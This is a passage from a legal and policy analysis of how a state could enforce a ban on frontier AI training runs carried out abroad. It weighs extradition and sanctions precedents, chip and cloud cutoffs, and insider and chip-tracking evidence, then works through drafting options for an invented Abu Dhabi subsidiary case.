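Even where a treaty exists, extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. The United States sought to try Ian Norris, the former head of the British engineering company Morgan Crucible, for price-fixing, but in 2008 the House of Lords ruled that price-fixing alone had not been a crime in Britain at the time of his alleged conduct. The United States obtained his extradition two years later on charges that he had obstructed the investigation, and a jury convicted him. A host state that permitted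 frontier training would refuse a request based on the training itself, but it might extradite someone for lying to a bank or a chip supplier if it wanted to cooperate.

The engineer would be at greater risk of arrest when she travelled. Lawrence Hoskins did all his work on the Indonesian contract outside the United States, but American agents arrested him in 2014 when he landed in the US Virgin Islands. Third countries can also arrest people at the United States' request. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Vancouver airport in December 2018 because the United States accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. A Canadian judge held that the alleged conduct would also be fraud in Canada, although Canada no longer had comparable sanctions on Iran.

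Meng's case also shows that such an arrest can put the arresting country's citizens at risk. China detained two Canadians within days of her arrest and held them for more than 1,000 days, until prosecutors made a deal with Meng and she flew home. A small member state might hesitate to arrest a senior engineer from a Chinese laboratory.

The closest precedent for an American engineer in Abu Dhabi is a computer hacking case. Three former American intelligence or military personnel worked for DarkMatter, an Emirati company that ran hacking operations for the UAE government. In 2021 they settled criminal charges, which included providing defence services without an American licence. They agreed to pay about $1.7 million, cooperate with investigators and never again seek a US security clearance. Although the UAE had not handed them over, they apparently preferred settling to avoiding American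 territory for life, and many AI engineers would probably do the same.

The State Department can also revoke the passport of a citizen who faces a felony warrant. Revocation limits her travel but can strengthen her ties to the host state. After the United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in 2013, he was stranded at a Moscow airport, and Russia gave him asylum and later citizenship.

### Fines, licences, chips and banks

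A home state can do far more to a company with a large domestic business, because it can fine the company, take away its licences and government contracts, and seize its property. Often the threat is enough. Corcoran describes how Alcan, a Canadian aluminium company, turned down a million-dollar Chinese order in 1958 because it feared for its sales in the United States. It did so even though its majority ownership was spread across thousands of American investors, which made it doubtful that the American rules covered it or that anyone would have prosecuted it.

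Cutting off a foreign company's supplies can put more pressure on it than a fine. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over exports to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE said that its main operations had stopped. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. ZTE's largest shareholder was linked to the Chinese state, but that link did not protect the company, because it could not build its products without American chips.

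Cloud services can be cut off even faster, though courts in the host state may intervene. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. An Emirati developer that rented American servers could likewise ask a local court to order the service restored. The court could enforce the order against the provider's staff and property in the UAE, but not against engineers controlling the servers from Seattle.

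Sanctions can make life difficult for individuals by cutting them off from banks. After the United States sanctioned Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, in 2020, she said she kept piles of cash at home because no bank would serve her. A home state could threaten a few chief scientists with the same treatment, but this would be harder to justify for hundreds of ordinary engineers. Washington also usually relies on criminal law to deal with its own citizens.

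State ownership does not always protect a laboratory from prosecution. In 2023, in a case about the Turkish bank Halkbank, the US Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not prevent the criminal prosecution of a state-owned company. A conviction would have little effect on a laboratory that had no American property and whose government ignored the judgment. But some state-backed investors have a lot to lose. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns a stake in OpenAI, and the UAE's planned data centres depend on American chips.

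### Evidence from insiders and remote monitoring

Before it can punish anyone, the home state has to find out about the training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways for states to check on one another. The simplest is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which a host state that refused to help would not allow.

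Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, and these need less help from the host state. A frontier run involves many people, and some of them will have family or careers in member states. The home state could offer them immunity, a visa or a reward. An engineer who brought out training logs could prove the size of the run and who took part.

Tracking chips is the other promising method. Scher and Thiergart prefer it to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Chips, or small processors added to them, could prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. This would need new or modified chips and strong protection for the secret key inside each one, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The method would also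 show only where a chip was, so the home state would need other evidence of what the chip had computed.

A developer that expected surveillance could spread a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several facilities with around 5,000 chips each might train a large model together, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites. Watching them would matter most for a ban with a low threshold. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a single 5,000-chip site would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half days.

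Host states have often made it illegal to send evidence abroad. Ontario passed such a law in 1947, after an American grand jury demanded records from more than 50 Canadian companies. In the 1970s Mobil told Congress that it could not find out whether its South African subsidiary's oil had reached Rhodesia in breach of United Nations sanctions. South African law, it said, made it a crime to send out information that would harm the country's security interests. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An American parent could therefore ask its subsidiary for training records and receive nothing. Reports that the subsidiary had sent regularly before any dispute began would be harder for the host state to suppress.

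The table shows estimates of how well each tool would work against an American engineer who has moved to Abu Dhabi, a developer with shares listed in New York, and a laboratory owned by the host government. The ratings are inferences from the cases above.

| Tool | Engineer | Listed company | State-backed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extradition | Very weak while the work is legal in the host state | Useful only against its executives | Almost none |
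| Arrest on travel | Strong if she wants to come home | Strong against executives | Moderate, with a risk of retaliation |
| Fines and seized assets | Moderate, if she has property at home | Strong | Weak, unless it or its owner invests abroad |
| Loss of licences and contracts | Little effect, unless she plans to return to regulated work | Strong | Weak |
| Chips, cloud services and banks | Banks only, and rarely justified | Very strong | Strong until it has its own chips |
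| Insiders and remote monitoring | Insiders could identify her | Strong, with reporting duties at home | Moderate, if foreigners work there |

### Leaving the home state

People and companies can also try to escape a ban by cutting their ties with the state that imposed it. An American can renounce her citizenship before a consular officer abroad. Gerald Yin's apparent change of nationality while he ran a Chinese chip company suggests that some valuable people would give up their citizenship.

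Tax law has the most developed responses to people renouncing citizenship. Americans who renounce with a net worth of at least $2 million, or a high average tax bill, must generally pay tax as if they had sold everything they owned the day before, apart from an exempt amount. A senior researcher with shares in an AI company could owe millions. Until 2008, the United States could instead tax some former citizens on their American income for ten years after they renounced. A 1996 law also lets officials refuse entry to people who renounced to avoid tax, though they have hardly ever used it.

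A training ban could add its own entry bar for researchers who renounced their citizenship and then joined an unlicensed project. That would be easier to justify than prosecuting them, because states have wide discretion over which foreigners they admit. A ban could also restrict in advance the later work of researchers with access to the most sensitive training methods. Congress did something similar in 2022, after the DarkMatter case, when it barred former staff in certain intelligence posts from advising foreign governments on security matters for 30 months. A restriction on researchers would need a clear time limit and probably some compensation.

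A company can move its legal seat to the host state. After a wave of companies moved to Bermuda and similar places, the United States changed its tax law. Since 2004 it has generally treated a relocated company as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80 per cent of it, unless the group does substantial business in its new country. A training ban with the same ownership test would still cover a California developer that moved its legal seat to the United Arab Emirates. The ban would need to leave out the exception for substantial business, because a large data centre in Abu Dhabi might qualify.

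The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, before Meta bought it. In April 2026 Chinese regulators reportedly ordered the two companies to undo the sale. The regulators had leverage because some of Manus's people and technology had come from China. The United States would have similar leverage over a developer that moved abroad but still had staff, customers or investors in the country.

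Selling the subsidiary is an easier way to escape the ban. Export controls would still apply to its American chips and controlled technical data, so the buyer might need a licence. But the Commerce Department abandoned its only control on model weights in May 2025 without ever enforcing it, and published research is exempt. The buyer could therefore keep the partly trained model and much of the know-how unless the ban itself prohibited the transfer.

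The last option is to hire only local staff. The parent would then have to stay out of the project almost completely. If its American engineers taught controlled technology to their replacements, export law would treat that as an export, even if they did so in California. A ban that also covered assistance would reach money, code and advice from the parent. But it could not stop Emirati or French engineers from using skills they already had, and the host state might be able to recruit enough skilled engineers elsewhere.

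### Would a ban mainly drive talent abroad?

A training ban with vague terms and long prison sentences could drive away foreign researchers, who can leave without giving up any citizenship. Critics of a ban can point to Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. American officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950 because they suspected him of communism, then kept him in the country for five years. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. More recently, Yu Xie and colleagues found that more Chinese-born scientists left the United States after the government began a campaign against Chinese espionage in 2018. Many of them had done nothing wrong but felt unsafe.

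These cases show how a government's treatment of people it suspects can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence about a clear rule that applies to everyone. Most researchers would also have non-legal reasons to stay, including family, salaries and colleagues. Those who left would need a country with enough chips, so the emigrants who mattered most would probably be the few whom a foreign government could offer both citizenship and a large cluster.

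Supporters of a ban reply that it does not have to stop everyone. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that members can make evasion "difficult and costly" and that a delay of several decades might be enough. It compares this with nuclear weapons, which spread more slowly than many experts expected. It also argues that most governments would join once they understood the danger. If a government still refused, it would accept military force as a last resort, and it cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

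Force would be legally doubtful. The UN Charter allows it only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. A ban could still delay a foreign project without force, but the length of the delay would depend on the compute threshold. Suppose a ban on assistance, combined with chip controls, left the project with 10,000 chips instead of 100,000. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would then take more than three years instead of about four months, and much of the hardware would be out of date before it finished. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would still take little more than a day. For a ban with that lower threshold, losing experienced engineers might delay the project more than losing chips, but nobody has a good estimate of how long that delay would be.

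## How would a law have to be written to cover one offshore training run?

A state's training ban would need separate clauses for the parent company, its foreign subsidiary and the state's nationals who work there. Even then, it would not cover most of the staff in the example below, who are local people with no tie to that state. Each clause that closes a gap also covers some people whose work is harmless, so a drafter has to decide which gaps to accept.

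### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, the United States has joined a training agreement and banned unlicensed training runs above 10²⁵ operations. The UAE has not joined and allows such runs without a licence. A California company owns 70 per cent of a subsidiary formed in Abu Dhabi, and an Emirati fund owns the rest.

The subsidiary has 200 staff in Abu Dhabi. Sixty are US nationals, 20 are US permanent residents, and 120 are local people. Of the US nationals, 45 are engineers who design and operate the run, and 15 work in finance, recruitment and administration.

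The subsidiary trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, thirty times the threshold, on chips it rents from an Emirati data centre. With 30,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run takes about 116 days and passes the threshold on the fourth day. The parent's board in San Francisco approved the budget and the parent lent the money, but nobody there does any technical work. Nobody has applied for an American licence.

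### Four ways to write the ban

A territorial ban forbids only unlicensed training in the United States. ControlAI's draft British bill is also territorial. In the hypothetical case, all the training happens in Abu Dhabi, so the staff commit no offence. The board's vote and the loan probably wouldn't make the parent company liable.

A nationality ban also forbids US nationals and American companies to train, or take part in training, anywhere in the world. Section 229, the American chemical weapons offence, works this way. A ban with the same wording would make the 45 engineers liable. It would also apply to the parent, but the parent could argue that it neither trained the model nor took part.

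A control ban also covers foreign companies that US nationals or American companies own or control, as the sanctions on Iran do. The parent's 70 per cent stake is well above the 50 per cent that those sanctions require, so the subsidiary would break the law and the parent would pay a civil penalty. Such bans are rare. Most American sanctions rest on a 1977 law on economic emergencies. The Iran programme is the only one under that law that extends most of its prohibitions to controlled foreign companies, according to the *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, a specialist commentary on the Treasury's rules. The Cuban rules also cover such companies, but they rest on an older statute.

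A support ban extends the nationality ban to any help that nationals and American companies knowingly give to someone else's run. It is modeled on the export rules on weapons. The parent's loan would count as support, and so would the work of the 15 finance and administrative staff if they knew what it was for.

| Drafting model | Who is liable | Who is not liable |
|---|---|---|
| Territory only | Probably nobody | All 200 staff, the subsidiary and probably the parent |
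| Nationals and domestic companies | The 45 engineers who are nationals | The other 15 nationals, 20 permanent residents, 120 local staff, the subsidiary and probably the parent |
| Nationals plus entities they own or control | The 45 engineers, the subsidiary and the parent | The other 15 nationals, 20 permanent residents and 120 local staff |
| Nationals plus any support they give | All 60 nationals, if they know what their work supports, and the parent | 20 permanent residents, 120 local staff and the subsidiary |

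Congress could combine the control and support clauses, which would make the parent, the subsidiary and all 60 nationals liable. The other 140 people could still finish the run if the Emirati fund paid for it.

Replacing "national" with "US person" would add the 20 permanent residents and bring the number of staff covered to 80. The United States would have a weaker claim to jurisdiction over any of those residents who had moved to Abu Dhabi for good.

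The effect of a nationality clause also depends on whom the developer hires. Graylin and Rosenwasser's article *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), which criticises the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories as high as 70 per cent. Some of those people will have become citizens, but a developer that planned ahead could probably still fill many of the 45 engineering posts with people the ban did not cover.

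### If the parent owns only 40 per cent

If the parent sold 30 per cent of the subsidiary to the Emirati fund before the run began, the subsidiary would no longer meet the 50 per cent test in the Iran sanctions. The sanctions' broader test of control could still cover it if the parent appointed the chief scientist.

A drafter could add a clause that treats a foreign company as controlled if an American shareholder, whatever the size of its stake, has the power to start, stop or direct the training run. Without the limit to shareholders, the clause would make cloud providers responsible for all their customers' training, because they can usually suspend a customer's service.

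The drawback is that minority investors often have a veto over large budgets, even when they don't want to help run the company. An American pension fund with such a veto could become responsible for a laboratory it could not otherwise influence. Several member states might also claim jurisdiction over the same joint venture. If a French company held another 30 per cent and shared the power to stop the run, the venture could need licences from both Washington and Paris.

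The support clause would close this gap with less argument about corporate structure, because a parent's loan helps the run equally whether the parent owns 40 or 70 per cent of the offshore company. To spare ordinary investors, the clause could apply only to people who provide money specifically for the training or who know that a large part of their money will go to it.

### If the developer splits the run

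Suppose the subsidiary trains a smaller model in four parts of 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations each. Each part is below the threshold of 10²⁵, but together they use 3.2 × 10²⁵. Engineers can still produce one model by saving the weights at the end of each part and loading them at the start of the next. Splitting the original run of 3 × 10²⁶ in this way would take at least thirty parts, which would be harder to pass off as separate projects.

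The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website sets its limits for each run. Its lower limit for post-training would help if a court treated the last three parts as post-training because they start from an existing model. But the subsidiary would argue that it was continuing the original training.

A clearer clause would add up all the operations that contribute to a model, including those used to train any earlier version it started from. On its own, though, this clause could make ordinary research abroad a crime. An American postdoctoral researcher in Singapore might download an openly available model that took 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, then use another 0.2 × 10²⁵ to improve its medical Chinese. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would cross the threshold. If the original model had already used 4 × 10²⁵, any further training, however brief, would be illegal.

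The law could avoid this by counting earlier operations only when the same developer, or people working with it, performed them. Its test of cooperation would have to be broad enough to cover four companies that one investor had set up to do a part each. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act address a related problem by generally giving a company that modifies someone else's model the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

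Adding up the parts of a split run will not keep the threshold effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model as capable as the one trained in four parts would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 0.4 × 10²⁵ the year after that, so a developer willing to wait could stay under the threshold without splitting the run.

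### If staff advise from home

Suppose five of the American engineers move back to San Francisco and advise the Abu Dhabi team by video call for a few hours a week. They would then be acting in the United States, so a court would not need to decide whether the ban applies abroad. A territorial ban that forbade only training would still not cover them, because advising is not obviously training. A few hours of advice a week also probably wouldn't amount to the "substantial part" of the work that ControlAI's draft requires.

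A clause against assistance would cover the engineers, but they could argue that there was no offence to assist, because the subsidiary is a foreign company doing something legal in its own country. The Iran sanctions avoid this problem by banning help with any foreign transaction that an American could not legally have carried out, as the older rules reprinted in Chan Robles' *Iranian Transactions Regulations* show. A training ban could likewise forbid help with any foreign run that would need a licence if an American company conducted it.

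Section 229 deals with the problem differently, by making chemical weapons work unlawful for "any person" and listing the cases American courts may try in a separate subsection. It also forbids assistance "in any way", according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chemical Weapons* (2011). An American who helped a foreign chemist would therefore arguably be assisting a violation, even if no American court could try the chemist.

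Those words would cover far too much if Congress copied them for AI. A Berkeley professor who explained to a former student why a training run kept failing might be committing a crime. So might a volunteer who fixed a bug in open-source software the subsidiary used, or an American lecturer in Abu Dhabi whose students worked at the subsidiary.

The export rules exclude published information and fundamental research, but that exclusion does not limit their main ban on supporting weapons work, according to the eCFR. A drafter who copied the main ban would have to add the exclusion to protect such work. Restricting the offence to services for a particular run that the adviser knows is unlicensed would protect most teaching and open-source work, but it would also let an engineer give general lessons to a foreign laboratory just before its run began.

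The government has also found "support" hard to define. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed to clarify the term and extend the restrictions to more foreign military and intelligence users. The August 2026 text of the rule does not include the additional users.

### If engineers change citizenship midway

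Suppose ten of the American engineers become Emirati citizens and renounce their US citizenship on day 60 of the 116-day run. A nationality ban would apply to what they did during the first 59 days, but whether they had committed an offence by then would depend on how Congress defined it. If the offence was taking part in a run that had passed the threshold, they would have committed it by the fourth day. If it was producing a finished model, they would no longer have been Americans when the offence took place.

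The drafter can avoid this by making the offence begin early. S. 2938, a Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI, defines a developer to include someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", according to congress.wiki. ControlAI's draft treats each day that a person continues a forbidden activity as a new offence. Either approach would make the ten engineers liable for the first 59 days. ControlAI's draft would also let courts impose a further daily fine on a company of up to 5 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover.

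The law could cover the other 57 days by binding anyone who was a US national when she joined a run until that run ended. The drawbacks would outweigh the benefit. The engineers already face prosecution for the first half, so the extra clause would mostly lengthen their sentences. The United States would also be regulating people who were by then citizens only of the UAE, not all of whom would have changed citizenship to avoid the ban. Some countries require new citizens to give up their old nationality, and people often naturalise because of marriage or children.

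### If the host state orders the work

On day 60 the UAE orders the subsidiary to finish the run, and the California parent tells it to stop. The Iran rule on controlled companies, as published in the eCFR, exempts a gas pipeline from Azerbaijan and American intelligence work, but not compliance with a host government's orders. A training ban with the same text would make the subsidiary liable for obeying its own government, and the parent would pay the penalty for a violation it had tried to prevent.

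A defence for foreign compulsion would remove that unfairness. It should apply only to the people the foreign order binds, so that the UAE could not protect everyone involved by issuing a single order. The defence would excuse the subsidiary but not the parent if it kept lending money, since an Emirati order cannot compel a company in San Francisco to lend.

The law could also require anyone who relied on the defence to notify the American regulator within, say, ten days of the order. An engineer might break Emirati secrecy law by sending that notice, so she would need to be allowed to report after leaving. Refusing the defence to people who could have foreseen the order would come close to forbidding Americans to take AI jobs in non-member states, because almost any government might one day decide that a laboratory was essential to national security.

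### What a drafter must settle

A bill that covered the invented case and its variations would have to settle eight points.

1. An express statement of foreign reach. The Iran sanctions apply to a US person "wherever located", in the words of the eCFR's *Prohibited trade-related transactions with Iran; goods, technology, or services*. S. 2938 instead refers to systems for use in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably not be enough after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abitron* decision. The ban should repeat the clear wording in each offence, because judges consider each provision separately.

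2. The persons covered. The bill must choose between nationals and the wider group of US persons, and state the date on which a person's status counts. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to contribute to advanced AI research, so a ban on taking part in frontier training would directly affect few Americans. A ban on support could also affect bankers, recruiters and landlords.

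3. The forbidden act. A ban on training above a compute threshold gives people a number to check. ControlAI's draft also forbids work designed to materially improve certain skills, such as an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks by itself, which could cover a small project with little computing power. The Sanders bill would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its rules, according to Senator Sanders's office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. That wording might help against a company that moved a planned run abroad because of the ban. It would help less against one that had always trained there.

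4. Knowledge. Section 229 punishes only people who act "knowingly". The Iran rule on controlled companies also covers those who had reason to know. ControlAI's draft goes furthest, because a participant must prove that she had no intention of contributing to an offence, could not reasonably have known that she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A recruiter in Abu Dhabi would struggle to prove all three. Congress could require actual knowledge for ordinary employees and apply the "reason to know" standard to the parent and senior managers, who can demand the computing records.

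5. Aggregation of runs. The bill must state which computing counts as well as which runs belong together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes a disagreement over whether a threshold should include only the initial training or also post-training and the computing used to run the model. Including post-training makes splitting harder. Including everyday use would push a popular chatbot over the threshold simply because many people asked it questions.

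6. Licences for permitted work. Under the Iran rules, a controlled foreign company can apply for a licence itself and can also rely on many of the general licences open to Americans. A similar rule would let the Abu Dhabi subsidiary apply directly, without going through its parent. The bill should also deal with contracts that people signed before the ban. The Iran sanctions override them, while the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them when it reviews licences for work with Chinese chip plants. A short period for winding down old contracts would be fairer to employees, but a developer could use it to finish a run.

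7. A defence for foreign compulsion. The defendant should have to prove it, since she is the one who has the order and knows how it came about. For an engineer whom the host state will not let leave, it should be a complete defence. For a company, Congress might prefer to reduce the fine and still require the company to give up its copy of the model.

8. Credit for an equivalent foreign licence. A run that Britain had licensed under the same agreement should not need a second American licence, or joint projects between members would face two regulators and possibly two conflicting sets of conditions. A licence from a non-member state is harder to accept. The United States could recognise one if the host state used the same threshold, allowed inspections and could stop a run already under way. If each member decided this for itself, though, a government could recognise a weak licence to help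 its own companies. Members would do better to decide together, and to withdraw recognition if the host state stopped admitting inspectors.
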